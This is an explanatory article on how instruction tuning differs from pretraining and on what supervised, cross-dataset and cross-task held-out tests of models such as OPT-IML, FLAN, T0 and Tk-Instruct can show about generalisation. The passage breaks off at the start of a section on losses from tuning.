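# Instruction-Tuned and Pretrained-Only Language Models: What Held-Out Evaluation Can and Cannot Establish

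## The two kinds of model and how each is tested

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Many then add a much shorter stage, instruction tuning, in which the model trains on tasks phrased as instructions, together with their answers. Models usually score higher on benchmarks after instruction tuning. This gain could have several causes, though people often read it as a general ability to do tasks the model never trained on. Identifying these causes requires knowing what each stage trains and how each model is tested.

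### Pretraining

During pretraining the model makes a prediction at every position in a text, and the training procedure compares that prediction with the token that actually follows. For a document with tokens x_1, x_2 and so on, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

L = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the real next token. Every token in the document counts equally, and no part of it has the status of a question or an answer. A model with this training and no separate instruction-tuning stage is a pretrained-only model, or base model.

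Meta AI's OPT is a family of pretrained-only models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). The training corpus held about 180 billion tokens of mostly English text, including books, news, web pages and Reddit threads. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, so some of the text was repeated.

A base model treats an instruction as text to continue. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the largest OPT model handled direct commands and blunt questions badly. It tended to produce a simulated dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. Such a dialogue is a reasonable prediction of what would follow the instruction on a web forum.

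### Instruction tuning

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) describe instruction tuning as finetuning (further training of an already trained model) on a collection of datasets phrased as instructions. Their model was Google's FLAN. They reasoned that a model trained to perform many tasks from instructions would learn to follow instructions in general, including for tasks absent from its training.

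Meta AI then applied the method to OPT with far more tasks. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, gathered 1,991 tasks from eight existing collections and set aside some of them for testing, which left about 1,500 tasks and 17.9 million examples for training. They split each example i into a source s_i, which holds the instruction and the input, and a target t_i, which holds the answer. The loss is

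L = −Σ_i Σ_j log p(t_ij | s_i, t_i,<j)

Here t_ij is the j-th token of the answer to example i, and t_i,<j are the answer tokens before it. The source appears only to the right of the bar, so it influences every prediction, but the sum has no term for predicting the source itself. If the answer is three words long, the training signal from that example comes only from those three words, however long the instruction is. The one exception in training the final OPT-IML models was the 5% of ordinary pretraining text that Iyer and colleagues mixed in, for which the source is empty and the whole passage is the target.

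Leaving the prompt out of the loss remains common practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that loss on prompt tokens wastes training signal and can push a model towards memorising prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) argues against the practice because a model that gets no signal from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones, and full weight on the answers may make it overfit to common response patterns in the tuning data. It proposes giving prompt tokens a weight λ_p and answer tokens a weight λ_r. The usual loss sets (λ_p, λ_r) to (0, 1), and equal weights would restore plain next-token prediction over the whole example. The risk of overfitting to response patterns affects how to interpret a higher score, because a model can learn the expected form of an answer without getting better at finding the answer.

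Instruction tuning takes far less data and compute than pretraining. The OPT-IML models trained on about 2 billion tokens, which Iyer and colleagues report as 0.6% of OPT's pretraining budget. That percentage fits the 300 billion tokens of the training schedule; as a share of the 180-billion-token corpus, it would be about 1.1%. The 2 billion tokens include the instructions, which did not enter the loss. Tuning the 175-billion-parameter model took 72 hours on 128 GPUs, while pretraining it took about two months on 992 GPUs with twice the memory each.

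### One test item in several forms

COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is a dataset of small puzzles about cause and effect. One item has the premise "The terrorist set off the bomb." and two possible effects, "The bomb exploded." and "The bomb was deactivated."

An unfinished sentence is the natural test format for a base model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 on COPA this way, with prompts that break off after a word such as "because". The first row below presents the bomb item in this format. The other rows describe how the item appears in four of the collections that OPT-IML draws on.

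| Form | Prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text to continue | The terrorist set off the bomb, so | the bomb exploded. |
| FLAN | The terrorist set off the bomb. What is the effect? (then the word OPTIONS and a list of both alternatives) | The bomb exploded. |
| PromptSource | Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative. (then the premise, the word "so" and both alternatives) | The bomb exploded. |
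| Super-NaturalInstructions | A paragraph that defines the task and the input format and allows only "1" or "2" as output (then the premise and the numbered alternatives) | 1 |
| CrossFit | The premise and the alternatives, with the labels (A) and (B) and no instruction | The bomb exploded. |

COPA is one task, meaning one dataset with a defined input and output; Iyer and colleagues use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably. A template is the fixed wording around an item. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) prints the PromptSource template for COPA, which has slots for the premise and the two choices, and a rule that inserts "because" if the item concerns a cause and "so" if it concerns an effect. A program fills the slots from the dataset, so a task with ten templates gives ten versions of every item. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset.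 Up to three of them reversed the task, for instance by requesting a movie review when the original task is to judge one. Iyer and colleagues removed such templates because they change the task.

A task category, or cluster, is a group of tasks that researchers judge to be similar. Their judgements differ: COPA is classed as cause-effect classification in OPT-IML, commonsense reasoning in FLAN and sentence completion in *Multitask Prompted Training*. Iyer and colleagues concede that such assignments can be subjective. This matters for any test on a "new category", because whether a category counts as new depends on how researchers group the tasks.

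### Prompts with and without examples

A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples of the task. A few-shot prompt puts some before the item to be answered. GPT-3 was given ten to a hundred, as many as would fit, and OPT-IML was usually given five. The model's parameters don't change in either setting, because the examples are only more text for the model to condition on. Brown and colleagues called the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, even for people. For example, someone asked to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include without seeing a sample.

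The term "zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so an instruction-tuned model can be tested zero-shot after training on thousands of examples of a closely related task. Even for base models, Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

### Two ways to score an answer

Likelihood scoring needs a list of candidate answers. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to each candidate after the prompt, and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. For the bomb item this means comparing p("the bomb exploded" | prompt) with p("the bomb was deactivated" | prompt). The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer candidates start at a disadvantage, and Brown and colleagues therefore compared likelihood per token on most tasks. On three datasets they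 instead divided by the candidate's probability after a neutral cue:

p(candidate | prompt) / p(candidate | "Answer: ")

The division stops a phrase from winning merely because it is common.

In free generation, the model writes its own answer. Iyer and colleagues used greedy decoding, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token until an end marker appears or the output reaches 256 tokens. They then compared the output with a reference answer, using either exact match or Rouge-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order, even if other words come between them. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) compares generation and multiple-choice scoring with a further variant, which records the probability of the correct answer without comparing it with wrong candidates.

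A model can answer in the wrong form when it generates text, but not under likelihood scoring, where the tester supplies the possible answers. OPT-IML's validation set uses both methods for COPA. It scores the PromptSource and FLAN versions by accuracy over candidates, and the Super-NaturalInstructions versions by Rouge-L on generated text. Under Rouge-L, a model that writes "The bomb exploded." when the reference is "1" gets zero even though it has picked the right effect.

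Likelihood scoring has a weakness too, as Wei and colleagues point out. A model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", so that the bare word "yes" gets less probability than "no". They list the options at the end of the prompt to show the model which wordings count.

According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), likelihood scoring is more common for pretrained models, while exact match on generated answers is standard after post-training, which covers instruction tuning and any other training that follows pretraining. Anyone who compares a base model's score from one publication with a tuned model's score from another may well be comparing scores produced by different methods.

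Researchers also disagree about whether the two models should get the same prompt. Wei and colleagues gave their base model the GPT-3 prompts because they considered it unsuited to natural instructions. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall in list form, tested base models few-shot and tuned models zero-shot, arguing that a base model's failure on a zero-shot prompt could reflect either missing knowledge or a failure to understand the output format. That argument is sound, but the paper's conclusion that the comparison isolates the effect of the training stage is too strong, because only the base models get solved examples. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used identical sentence-completion prompts for both kinds of model, then added a follow-up with question prompts in each model's own format, out of concern that the shared prompts were unfair to the tuned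 models. A shared prompt favours the model whose training it resembles, but with separate prompts, both the model and the prompt differ.

### Four explanations of a higher score

Suppose a team tests OPT and OPT-IML on one benchmark and the tuned model scores ten points higher. At least four things could explain the difference. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) states the usual doubt as a choice between only two explanations, that tuning improves reasoning or that it merely induces surface-level pattern matching.

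Tuning may have made the model better at tasks in general, as Wei and colleagues hoped. If so, the model should also do better on kinds of task that were not in the tuning data.

Tuning may instead help the model use the prompt and answer format without changing what it can work out. Wei and colleagues suspected that base models do poorly zero-shot partly because the prompts look unlike pretraining text. A model that turns the bomb item into a forum conversation loses the point regardless of what information about bombs its parameters hold. If this explanation is right, adding solved examples to the base model's prompt should close much of the gap. Whether it is an alternative to a gain in general ability depends on the purpose of the comparison. For someone choosing a model to use, following the instruction is a large part of the ability, but for someone asking whether tuning improved the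 model's reasoning, a gap caused by the prompt reflects a flaw in how the test treated the base model.

A gain could also come from practice on similar tasks. When the tuning data includes some 1,500 tasks, most benchmarks will resemble at least one of them. To guard against this, when Wei and colleagues tested on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they also dropped the paraphrase datasets from tuning, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar task. A gain from practice is real, but it should shrink as the test task becomes less similar to the tuning tasks.

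A model may have memorised test items, because benchmarks circulate on the web and pretraining corpora come from it. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some in place and retraining was too expensive. OPT-IML starts from OPT's parameters, so anything OPT memorised is available to both models. Those memorised items widen the gap between their scores only if tuning makes them easier to retrieve. Test items in the tuning data help only the tuned model. Testing both models on new items from the same task would expose either problem.

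These causes can operate together, and a single score can't show how much each contributed to the ten points. Iyer and colleagues similarly note that a model can score low on detecting stereotypes because it has trouble with the output format, not necessarily because it is more biased. The 2 billion tokens used for tuning are only 0.6% of the pretraining budget, but they consist almost entirely of tasks and answers. That gives the model a great deal of practice and is enough for it to memorise some of them, so the small amount of tuning doesn't establish that format explains most of the gain. To separate the explanations, researchers need tests that differ in what the tuned model has already trained on. They therefore withhold examples, datasets or whole categories from tuning, and search the training data for contamination.

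## Three ways to hold data out of instruction tuning

To find out whether instruction tuning teaches a model more than the tasks it was tuned on, researchers have to leave some data out of tuning and test the model on it. They can leave out some examples from a dataset, a whole dataset, or every dataset of one kind, and a good score means something different in each case. Iyer and colleagues included all three kinds of test in one benchmark, OPT-IML Bench.

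### Building OPT-IML Bench

The tasks came from eight existing collections. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied most of them, 1,613. PromptSource had 280, CrossFit 159, FLAN 70 and T5 36. UnifiedSKG, which covers structured data such as databases, had 21, and ExMix and a set of reasoning datasets had 14 each. The total was 2,207, but the collections overlap a good deal. SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, appears in almost all of them. Iyer and colleagues therefore kept tasks from CrossFit, ExMix and T5 only if no other collection had them, which left 1,991 tasks.

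Even so, there are fewer than 1,991 distinct datasets, because duplicates among the larger collections were not removed. COPA, the source of the bomb item, appears in the validation set as separate tasks from FLAN, PromptSource and Super-NaturalInstructions.

The collections also group their tasks differently. The team mostly adopted the 76 categories of Super-NaturalInstructions. Where another collection made finer distinctions, as CrossFit does among kinds of question answering, they used the coarser label, and they merged near-synonyms such as "hate speech detection" and "toxic language detection". This produced a single list of over 100 categories. However, they unified the labels by hand only for the evaluation data, and their count of 93 categories for the tuning data is an estimate from a rough union of the original labels. This is a weak point, because a category that seems absent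 from tuning may be there under another name. To guard against that, they searched the full collection by hand for tasks that the labels had missed.

They then divided the tasks into 1,545 for tuning, 35 for validation and 87 for testing. These add up to 1,667, 324 short of the total. Part of the gap presumably comes from a rule that tuning and evaluation tasks could not share a source if this gave the model an unfair advantage. For example, if an answering task and a rewriting task use the same questions, a model tuned on one would have an advantage on the other. The team searched pairs of tasks for overlapping text, and removed one of the two if a manual check confirmed an unfair advantage.

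Iyer and colleagues used the validation tasks to choose the tuning settings, such as how much of the mix each collection should supply. They picked the settings with the best average over all three kinds of test. A validation task from a held-out category therefore influenced which model the team ended up with, even though it contributed no training examples. The 87 test tasks were reserved for the final scores. The separation is incomplete, because COPA helped to choose the settings and is also one of 14 standard datasets on which the team compared the finished models with OPT. The developers of T0, the model presented in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, were stricter. They chose among saved versions of their model using only the validation examples of datasets it had trained on.

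### The three settings

In the **supervised setting**, the test uses new examples of a task from the tuning mix. Iyer and colleagues held out the validation and test portions of the original datasets. Their validation set includes SQuAD for question answering, CNN/DailyMail for news summaries and Blended Skill Talk for dialogue. A gain over the base model shows that the tuned model learned the task rather than only memorizing the training examples. This is the standard test in machine learning, but it doesn't show how the model performs on tasks outside the mix.

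In the **cross-dataset setting**, the model is tested on a new dataset from a category it was tuned on. RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school examinations, tests question answering in a model tuned on SQuAD. Newsroom tests summarisation in a model tuned on CNN/DailyMail. A gain shows that the training carries over to texts and questions from another source. It doesn't show whether the model follows instructions in general or has only had a lot of practice at answering questions.

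In the **cross-task setting**, tuning excludes the whole category. The four such categories in the validation set are cause-effect classification, word analogy, grammar correction and stereotype detection. Those in the final tests include textual entailment (also called natural language inference) and coreference resolution (working out whom or what a pronoun refers to). If the categories mark real differences between tasks, practice on the same kind of task can't explain a gain in this setting.

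However, holding out a task category does not control for format. Tuning on almost any mix of instructions would teach a model to answer in the requested format, so a gain on held-out tasks may not mean that the model became better at tasks in general.

All this assumes that neither model has trained on the test items and that the prompts and scoring favour neither. It also concerns only the tuning data. *Multitask Prompted Training*, the T0 paper, observes that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is the same form as a supervised training set for question answering. A base model may therefore have trained on a task that was left out of the tuning mix.

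The level of a test depends on the tuning mix as well as on the test dataset. Iyer and colleagues list two reasoning datasets, StrategyQA and GSM8K, as cross-dataset tests. But when they compared different proportions of the collections, they used seven collections and left out the reasoning one, so the tuning data contained nothing labeled as reasoning. The two datasets became cross-dataset tests only when the team added reasoning data. The team also trained a variant, OPT-IML-Max, on all 1,991 tasks. This left no unseen tasks in the benchmark for that model, so they tested it on outside benchmarks.

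These settings have different names in different papers. Iyer and colleagues call them fully supervised, partially supervised (or partially held-out) and fully held-out. They use "cross-task generalization" for both settings with unseen datasets. From here on, "cross-task" refers only to the setting where the whole task category is absent from tuning.

The term "cross-task" can also describe a much weaker separation between training and test data. Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, trained models to predict human ratings of generated text, and defined a task as one dataset combined with one criterion. They took three tasks from TellMeWhy, a dataset of why-questions about stories: judging whether an answer is grammatical, whether it is valid, and whether the story makes the question answerable. Their cross-task model for one of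 these trains on everything except that task's own examples, including the other two TellMeWhy tasks. This wouldn't qualify even as a cross-dataset test under the shared-source rule of OPT-IML Bench.

"Held out" on its own is also ambiguous. Iyer and colleagues describe all the tasks in one set of results as held out, but note that two of them, WinoGender and CrowS-Pairs, don't come from held-out categories. The 14 standard datasets also mix cross-dataset and cross-task evaluation, so their average score doesn't measure either one alone.

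### A worked example

Suppose a team has six datasets in three categories and tunes a model on three of them. The datasets are invented.

| Dataset | What an item asks | Category | In tuning? | Level of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | A trivia question | Question answering | Yes | Supervised |
| Passages | A question about a short text | Question answering | No | Cross-dataset |
| Films | Whether a film review is positive | Sentiment | Yes | Supervised |
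| Meals | Whether a review shows that the diner liked the food | Sentiment | Yes | Supervised |
| Headlines | Whether a headline follows from an article | Entailment | No | Cross-task |
| Captions | Whether one caption follows from another | Entailment | No | Cross-task |

Suppose the tuned model beats its base model by 16 points on Passages, 12 on Headlines and 4 on Captions. The team reports average gains of 16 points in the cross-dataset setting and 8 in the cross-task setting.

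A colleague objects that Headlines is really question answering, since every item is a text with a yes/no question about it. If the team agrees and moves Headlines to question answering, a category the model was tuned on, it becomes a cross-dataset test. With the same model and the same answers, the cross-dataset gain falls to 14, the average of 16 and 12, and the cross-task gain falls to 4, because Captions is the only cross-task test left.

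Moving a tuning dataset to another task category can affect more results. The colleague might instead leave Headlines where it was and argue that Meals is an entailment dataset, because the model has to judge whether "the diner liked the food" follows from the review. Meals would still be supervised, because the model trained on it. But tuning would now include entailment, so Headlines and Captions would both become cross-dataset tests, and the team would have no cross-task result.

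If the team had accepted that argument before tuning, they would have had to drop Meals to keep entailment held out, and would have trained a different model.

### Three earlier designs

OPT-IML Bench took most of its held-out categories from earlier projects so that its results could be compared with theirs. Those projects differed in what they held out.

For FLAN, Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into twelve clusters. They counted a dataset as unseen only if tuning had included nothing from any cluster it belongs to, whereas some earlier researchers had required only that the dataset itself be absent. They tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, using the other clusters, so the reported FLAN results come from several models. This method lets them tune on nearly all the remaining data before each test, without permanently excluding any cluster. But each model took about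 60 hours to tune on 128 TPU cores. And if a developer then tunes one model on all twelve clusters for release, no held-out cluster remains for testing it.

Wei and colleagues also excluded clusters from tuning if they were too similar to the one being tested. They dropped paraphrase datasets when testing on natural language inference, and vice versa. Reading comprehension with commonsense resembles two other clusters, so they dropped both reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning when testing on it, and dropped it when testing on either of those. These exclusions can greatly reduce the data available for tuning. In an experiment on the effect of adding clusters, they held out three of the twelve clusters and excluded two more for similarity, which left seven for tuning.

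T0 is a single model with a fixed set of held-out categories. Its developers had 62 datasets in twelve categories, which they call "tasks", and held out natural language inference, coreference resolution, word sense disambiguation and sentence completion. *Multitask Prompted Training* explains the choice of inference by analogy with people, most of whom never train on the task but still find it intuitive. The scores for all four categories come from the same model, so differences between them can't be due to differences in training. The drawbacks are that those categories never contribute to tuning and that the result depends on which four the developers picked.

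T0's developers also trained two variants of the same size on more datasets, T0+ and T0++, which show how easily the level of a test changes within one family of models. T0 trained on no sentence-completion datasets, so COPA, which the developers place in that category, is a cross-task test for it. T0+ trained on HellaSwag, another sentence-completion dataset, so COPA is a cross-dataset test for that model. T0++ trained on COPA itself, so the test is supervised. The developers nonetheless list COPA among the datasets on which T0++ outperforms FLAN, and the FLAN model in that comparison had not been tuned on any commonsense datasets.

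The third design has far more tasks. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types and selected twelve types by hand for evaluation. These twelve types contain 154 tasks, 119 in an English track and 35 in a track for other languages. The test set has up to 100 examples from each task, for a total of 15,310. The number of tasks per type varies widely. Grammar correction has one, while cause-effect classification has several dozen, most of them versions of COPA in various languages. The number of held-out tasks is therefore a poor guide to how many kinds of task the test covers.

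Wang and colleagues also removed any tuning task that came from the same dataset as a test task, as OPT-IML Bench later did. This left 757 tuning tasks for the English track and 1,271 for the other track, compared with up to 1,462 without the rule. The rule matters more in this collection than in FLAN or T0 because contributors often made several tasks from one dataset. Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, appears under both coreference resolution and question rewriting. Without the rule, if only one of those task types had been held out, a model could have been tuned on the same sentences it was tested on.

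These differences make scores hard to compare across projects. BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, is a cross-dataset test for OPT-IML but a cross-task test for FLAN, because Wei and colleagues removed all reading comprehension datasets from FLAN's instruction tuning before testing it on BoolQ. Iyer and colleagues compared the two models on BoolQ and 14 other datasets, but acknowledge that differences in the held-out clusters, among other things, make it hard to attribute OPT-IML's results to its larger number of training tasks.

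### Where one category ends and the next begins

Every cross-task result depends on how tasks are grouped, and none of these teams defends its grouping very hard. Wei and colleagues admit "a degree of subjectivity", and T0's developers call the categorisation of language tasks "fuzzy". Iyer and colleagues also call the assignment subjective, and give the example of toxicity detection, which can take the form of textual entailment. The model is given a comment from a website and has to judge whether "This comment is toxic" follows from it. It needs the same knowledge of insults and slurs in either form.

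OPT-IML Bench includes toxicity detection datasets in tuning and holds out the entailment category. Someone who counts toxicity tasks as entailment has to conclude that the model was tuned on entailment, just as with Meals in the worked example. But sentiment and topic classification can also be reworded as entailment, using statements such as "This review is positive" and "This article is about sport." By that argument, no mix with even one classification task could hold out entailment. A usable boundary between categories needs a narrower criterion than whether one task can be reworded as another.

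This problem arose when Iyer and colleagues used an entailment version of WinoGender, a set of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of one pronoun. The entailment format puts it in a held-out category, but they describe it as one of two datasets outside the held-out categories.

Tasks can be grouped by format, meaning their inputs and outputs, or by the knowledge or skill they require. OPT-IML and T0 both lean towards format. *Multitask Prompted Training*, the T0 paper, concedes that grouping by content makes more sense in principle, because most people would regard a history exam and a physics exam as different tasks and care less whether either is multiple choice. T0's developers gave up on content because they couldn't settle what counts as commonsense, which different datasets take to include anything from grade-school science to American cultural norms. Grouping by format also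 left some cases unclear. The paper's text places ARC, a set of science questions, under multiple-choice question answering, but its table of datasets lists ARC under closed-book question answering.

How researchers group tasks affects what a cross-task score means. If they group by format, the held-out tasks have a new form, but tuning may have covered the knowledge they require. T0, for example, was trained on Cosmos QA, a multiple-choice dataset that requires commonsense reasoning, before it was tested on COPA, which also requires it. FLAN held out its commonsense cluster and the most closely related cluster before testing on COPA. This makes FLAN's result a better test of transfer to a new skill than T0's, which mainly tests transfer to a new form of question.

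Unlike Wei and colleagues, T0's developers kept three paraphrase datasets in training while they tested on inference. They argue that inference runs in one direction and paraphrase in both, and report that when one of them read through two inference datasets, almost none of the entailed pairs were also paraphrases. Earlier researchers had also found that training on a paraphrase dataset before an inference dataset worsened results on the inference dataset.

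The first reason shows that the two tasks have different correct answers, but a model could still learn from paraphrase data to compare the meanings of two sentences, which is most of what inference requires. The second is better evidence because it measures transfer directly. But it comes from training on just two datasets, one after the other, whereas T0 trained on dozens mixed together. Dropping the paraphrase data, as FLAN did, has little downside and avoids the dispute over whether it teaches inference. T0's developers did the same with sentence completion, which they held out because it might be too similar to inference.

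Holding out tasks by category label can also leave data closely related to the test in the tuning set. The reasoning collection in OPT-IML Bench includes e-SNLI and WinoWhy. Wang and colleagues classify tasks from e-SNLI as textual entailment and one from WinoWhy as coreference resolution, and OPT-IML holds out both categories. If category labels were the only safeguard, the two datasets could enter tuning as "reasoning". The rule on shared sources should exclude e-SNLI, which derives from SNLI, one of Iyer and colleagues' test datasets. But that rule can't exclude a dataset that requires the same skill and uses different sentences. Finding one would require a person to read through the tasks, and T0's developers say that checking every question-answering dataset for hidden entailment or coreference questions was impractical.

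T0's developers tried to get around the difficulty with BIG-bench, a collection of tasks that many researchers wrote to test language models on new and difficult skills. They used 14 of the tasks and considered much overlap with T0's training unlikely, given the collection's purpose. This approach relies on judging whether a task is new rather than which category it belongs to, and novelty is easier to accept for some tasks than for others. Logic grid puzzles look like nothing in T0's training mix, but telling true statements from common misconceptions is closer to SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which T0 did train.

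## What tests at the three levels have found

Early experiments found that instruction tuning improved performance at all three levels, and that gains on unseen tasks were larger when the tuning mix contained more tasks. But they rarely tested the same items at two levels, so they did not establish how much practice on similar tasks contributes to the gains. Since late 2024, developers have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a gain on a familiar benchmark carries over to a new benchmark for the same skill.

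### More tasks in tuning

Iyer and colleagues tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT on 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 randomly chosen tasks, with each set containing the smaller ones. Every set included the tasks for the supervised test. The averages below come from their results on the validation categories, weighted equally by category. Scores run from 0 to 100 and mix accuracy with Rouge-L. The five-shot averages leave out summarisation, which the team tested only zero-shot.

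| Setting | Zero-shot, 16 tasks | Zero-shot, 1,024 tasks | Five-shot, 16 tasks | Five-shot, 1,024 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 44.0 | 44.9 | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| Cross-dataset | 14.9 | 37.1 | 31.3 | 44.2 |
| Cross-task | 34.4 | 53.5 | 61.3 | 72.7 |

Adding a thousand tuning tasks raised zero-shot scores by about 20 points in both unseen settings. Scores in the supervised setting, which tests tasks already in the mix, barely changed, even though some of the added tasks came from the same categories. All the models compared are instruction-tuned, so these figures show the effect of more tuning tasks, not the gain over plain OPT.

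Part of the zero-shot improvement probably comes from learning what form the answer should take. On toxicity detection, the zero-shot score rose from 10.8 to 59.6. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model tuned on only 16 tasks scored 56.4, and the one tuned on 1,024 scored 65.2. Scores on cause-effect classification rose 38 points zero-shot but only 9 points five-shot. The 16-task model could evidently do much of both tasks once it had examples to imitate. But solved examples were no substitute for more tuning tasks on question answering, where the five-shot score still rose from 24.4 to 59.8.

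The averages also depend on how StrategyQA and GSM8K are classified. They are cross-dataset tests only if the tuning data includes reasoning data, and this experiment seems to have included none. The zero-shot reasoning scores never reached 5. Counting the two datasets as cross-task instead raises the zero-shot cross-dataset gain from 22 points to 28 and lowers the cross-task gain from 19 to 15.

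In an earlier experiment, Wei and colleagues added seven tuning clusters one at a time, starting with the one with the most datasets. The tests were all cross-task and covered inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. But each new cluster also added datasets, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more kinds of task from the effect of more tasks.

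Iyer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 4, 16, 64 and 93 categories, again starting with the largest. From 4 to 93 categories, the zero-shot cross-task average rose only from 52.4 to 54.5, and the five-shot average fell by about a point. The first four categories contained 673 tasks, which may be why the rest added little. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of kinds of task either.

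Wei and colleagues also tested whether training on many datasets would have been enough without instructions. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another on inputs that began with the name of the task and dataset. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters. The first model's inputs included instructions only at test time, so unfamiliar prompts could explain its low score. That explanation is less plausible for the second model, because the team also tested it with dataset names in the prompt, as in its training.

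### The Super-NaturalInstructions comparison

Wang and colleagues ran a larger cross-task test on the 119 tasks of their English track. Their model, Tk-Instruct, is a tuned version of Google's pretrained model T5. Every model received a definition of the task and two solved examples, and the scores are Rouge-L.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | 30.2 |
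| T0, tuned from T5, 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, no instruction tuning | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT, tuned from GPT-3, 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Tuning more than doubled T5's score. The untuned T5 did hardly better than a program that copies an answer from the prompt, though, so the 32-point gain starts from a very low baseline. InstructGPT gained only 7 points over GPT-3, which started higher. (Its training also used human preferences, and because OpenAI hasn't released the data, Wang and colleagues couldn't rule out overlap with their test tasks.)

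T0's result makes it harder to read these gains as a general ability. T0 is instruction-tuned and has the same size and origin as Tk-Instruct, yet it beat untuned T5 by only 2 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the prompts in T0's training differed too much in style from their own instructions. If they are right, tuning on dozens of datasets taught T0 to follow one style of instruction, which helped little with another.

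In further experiments with a 3-billion-parameter T5, each doubling of the number of tuning tasks raised the score on unseen tasks by roughly the same amount. Using more than 64 examples per task did not raise the score further.

### Comparing gains at different levels

Iyer and colleagues tested the finished OPT-IML models on 15 tasks with FLAN's prompts. The zero-shot average of the 175-billion-parameter model rose from 40.6 before tuning to 65.7 after. Eleven of the tasks are cross-task tests of inference and coreference, on which the average gain was about 23 points. The other four (BoolQ, OpenBookQA and the easy and challenge parts of ARC) are cross-dataset tests of question answering, on which it was about 30.

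It is tempting to credit the extra 6 or 7 points to practice on question answering. But the two groups contain different tasks, with different numbers of answer options and different room for improvement. CommitmentBank (CB), a small inference dataset, rose by 66.5 points, while Winogrande rose by 4.7, and both are cross-task tests. Without CB the cross-task gain drops to 19 points. Untuned OPT scored only 8.9 on CB, far below the 33 that guessing among three labels would give, though it scored 46.4 with the prompts its own developers had used. With five solved examples in the prompt, the gains are 19 points for the cross-task group and 22 for the cross-dataset group, so the difference between the levels shrinks to about 3. (The five-shot figures omit one coreference dataset, WSC, which has no few-shot version.)

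To measure the effect of the level itself, researchers would have to move one task between levels and keep everything else the same. They could take RACE, the school reading-comprehension questions, and tune the same base model three times:

- with no question answering in the mix, which makes RACE a cross-task test;
- with SQuAD and other question-answering datasets but not RACE, which makes it a cross-dataset test;
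- with RACE's own training examples as well, which makes it a supervised test.

The researchers would replace whatever they removed with unrelated data, so that each model trained on the same amount. All three models would answer the same RACE questions with the same prompts. The improvement from the first model to the second would measure the value of practice on the category, and the improvement from the second to the third would measure the value of practice on RACE itself. The researchers would need to repeat this for several datasets, because RACE might be unusual.

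OPT-IML comes close to the first of these steps. To study the effect of reasoning data, Iyer and colleagues made it 1% of the tuning mix and cut Super-NaturalInstructions by the same amount. This moved StrategyQA and GSM8K from cross-task to cross-dataset without changing the test. The average score on the two datasets rose from 2.4 to 31.3 zero-shot, and from 22.0 to 32.0 five-shot. However, the reference answers include written-out reasoning, and Rouge-L gives credit for any text that shares words with them. A model that learns to write out its steps will therefore score higher, even if its final answers are no better. The much smaller five-shot gain suggests that this accounts for a good part of the improvement.

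In the last row of the Super-NaturalInstructions table, Tk-Instruct has a cross-task score of 62.0, and a supervised model scores 74.3 on the same tasks. The supervised model was trained only on the test tasks and Tk-Instruct only on other tasks, so the two models differ in their whole tuning mix rather than in one task.

Some recent work has tried similar designs in narrower fields. *ArgBench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing arguments, tunes each model on every task except the target, and separately on the target task, treating the second result as an upper bound. Like the comparison from Wang and colleagues, this replaces the whole mix. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), on detecting hate speech, comes closer to the ideal. It trains one model on all its datasets and nine more, each without one dataset's training examples. The models generally did better on the omitted dataset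 than zero-shot prompting did. The paper calls this "cross-task learning", but similar hate-speech tasks remained in training for most of the datasets, so those tests are cross-dataset. *LatentGym* (2026) uses a stricter version of the design for models that learn from repeated play. It trains on three of four environments, which include hangman and word ladders, and compares the tuned model with its starting point on the fourth. This is a cross-task test if each environment counts as a category.

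### Losses on unseen tasks, and the question of size

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at a task outside the tuning mix. Iyer and colleagues tested three structured-data tasks from the UnifiedSKG collection. The tuning mix included Spider (writing database queries in SQL) but not DART (turning data into sentences) or MultiWoZ (recording what a customer has asked for so far in a conversation). The scores are Rouge-L for the 175-billion-parameter models.

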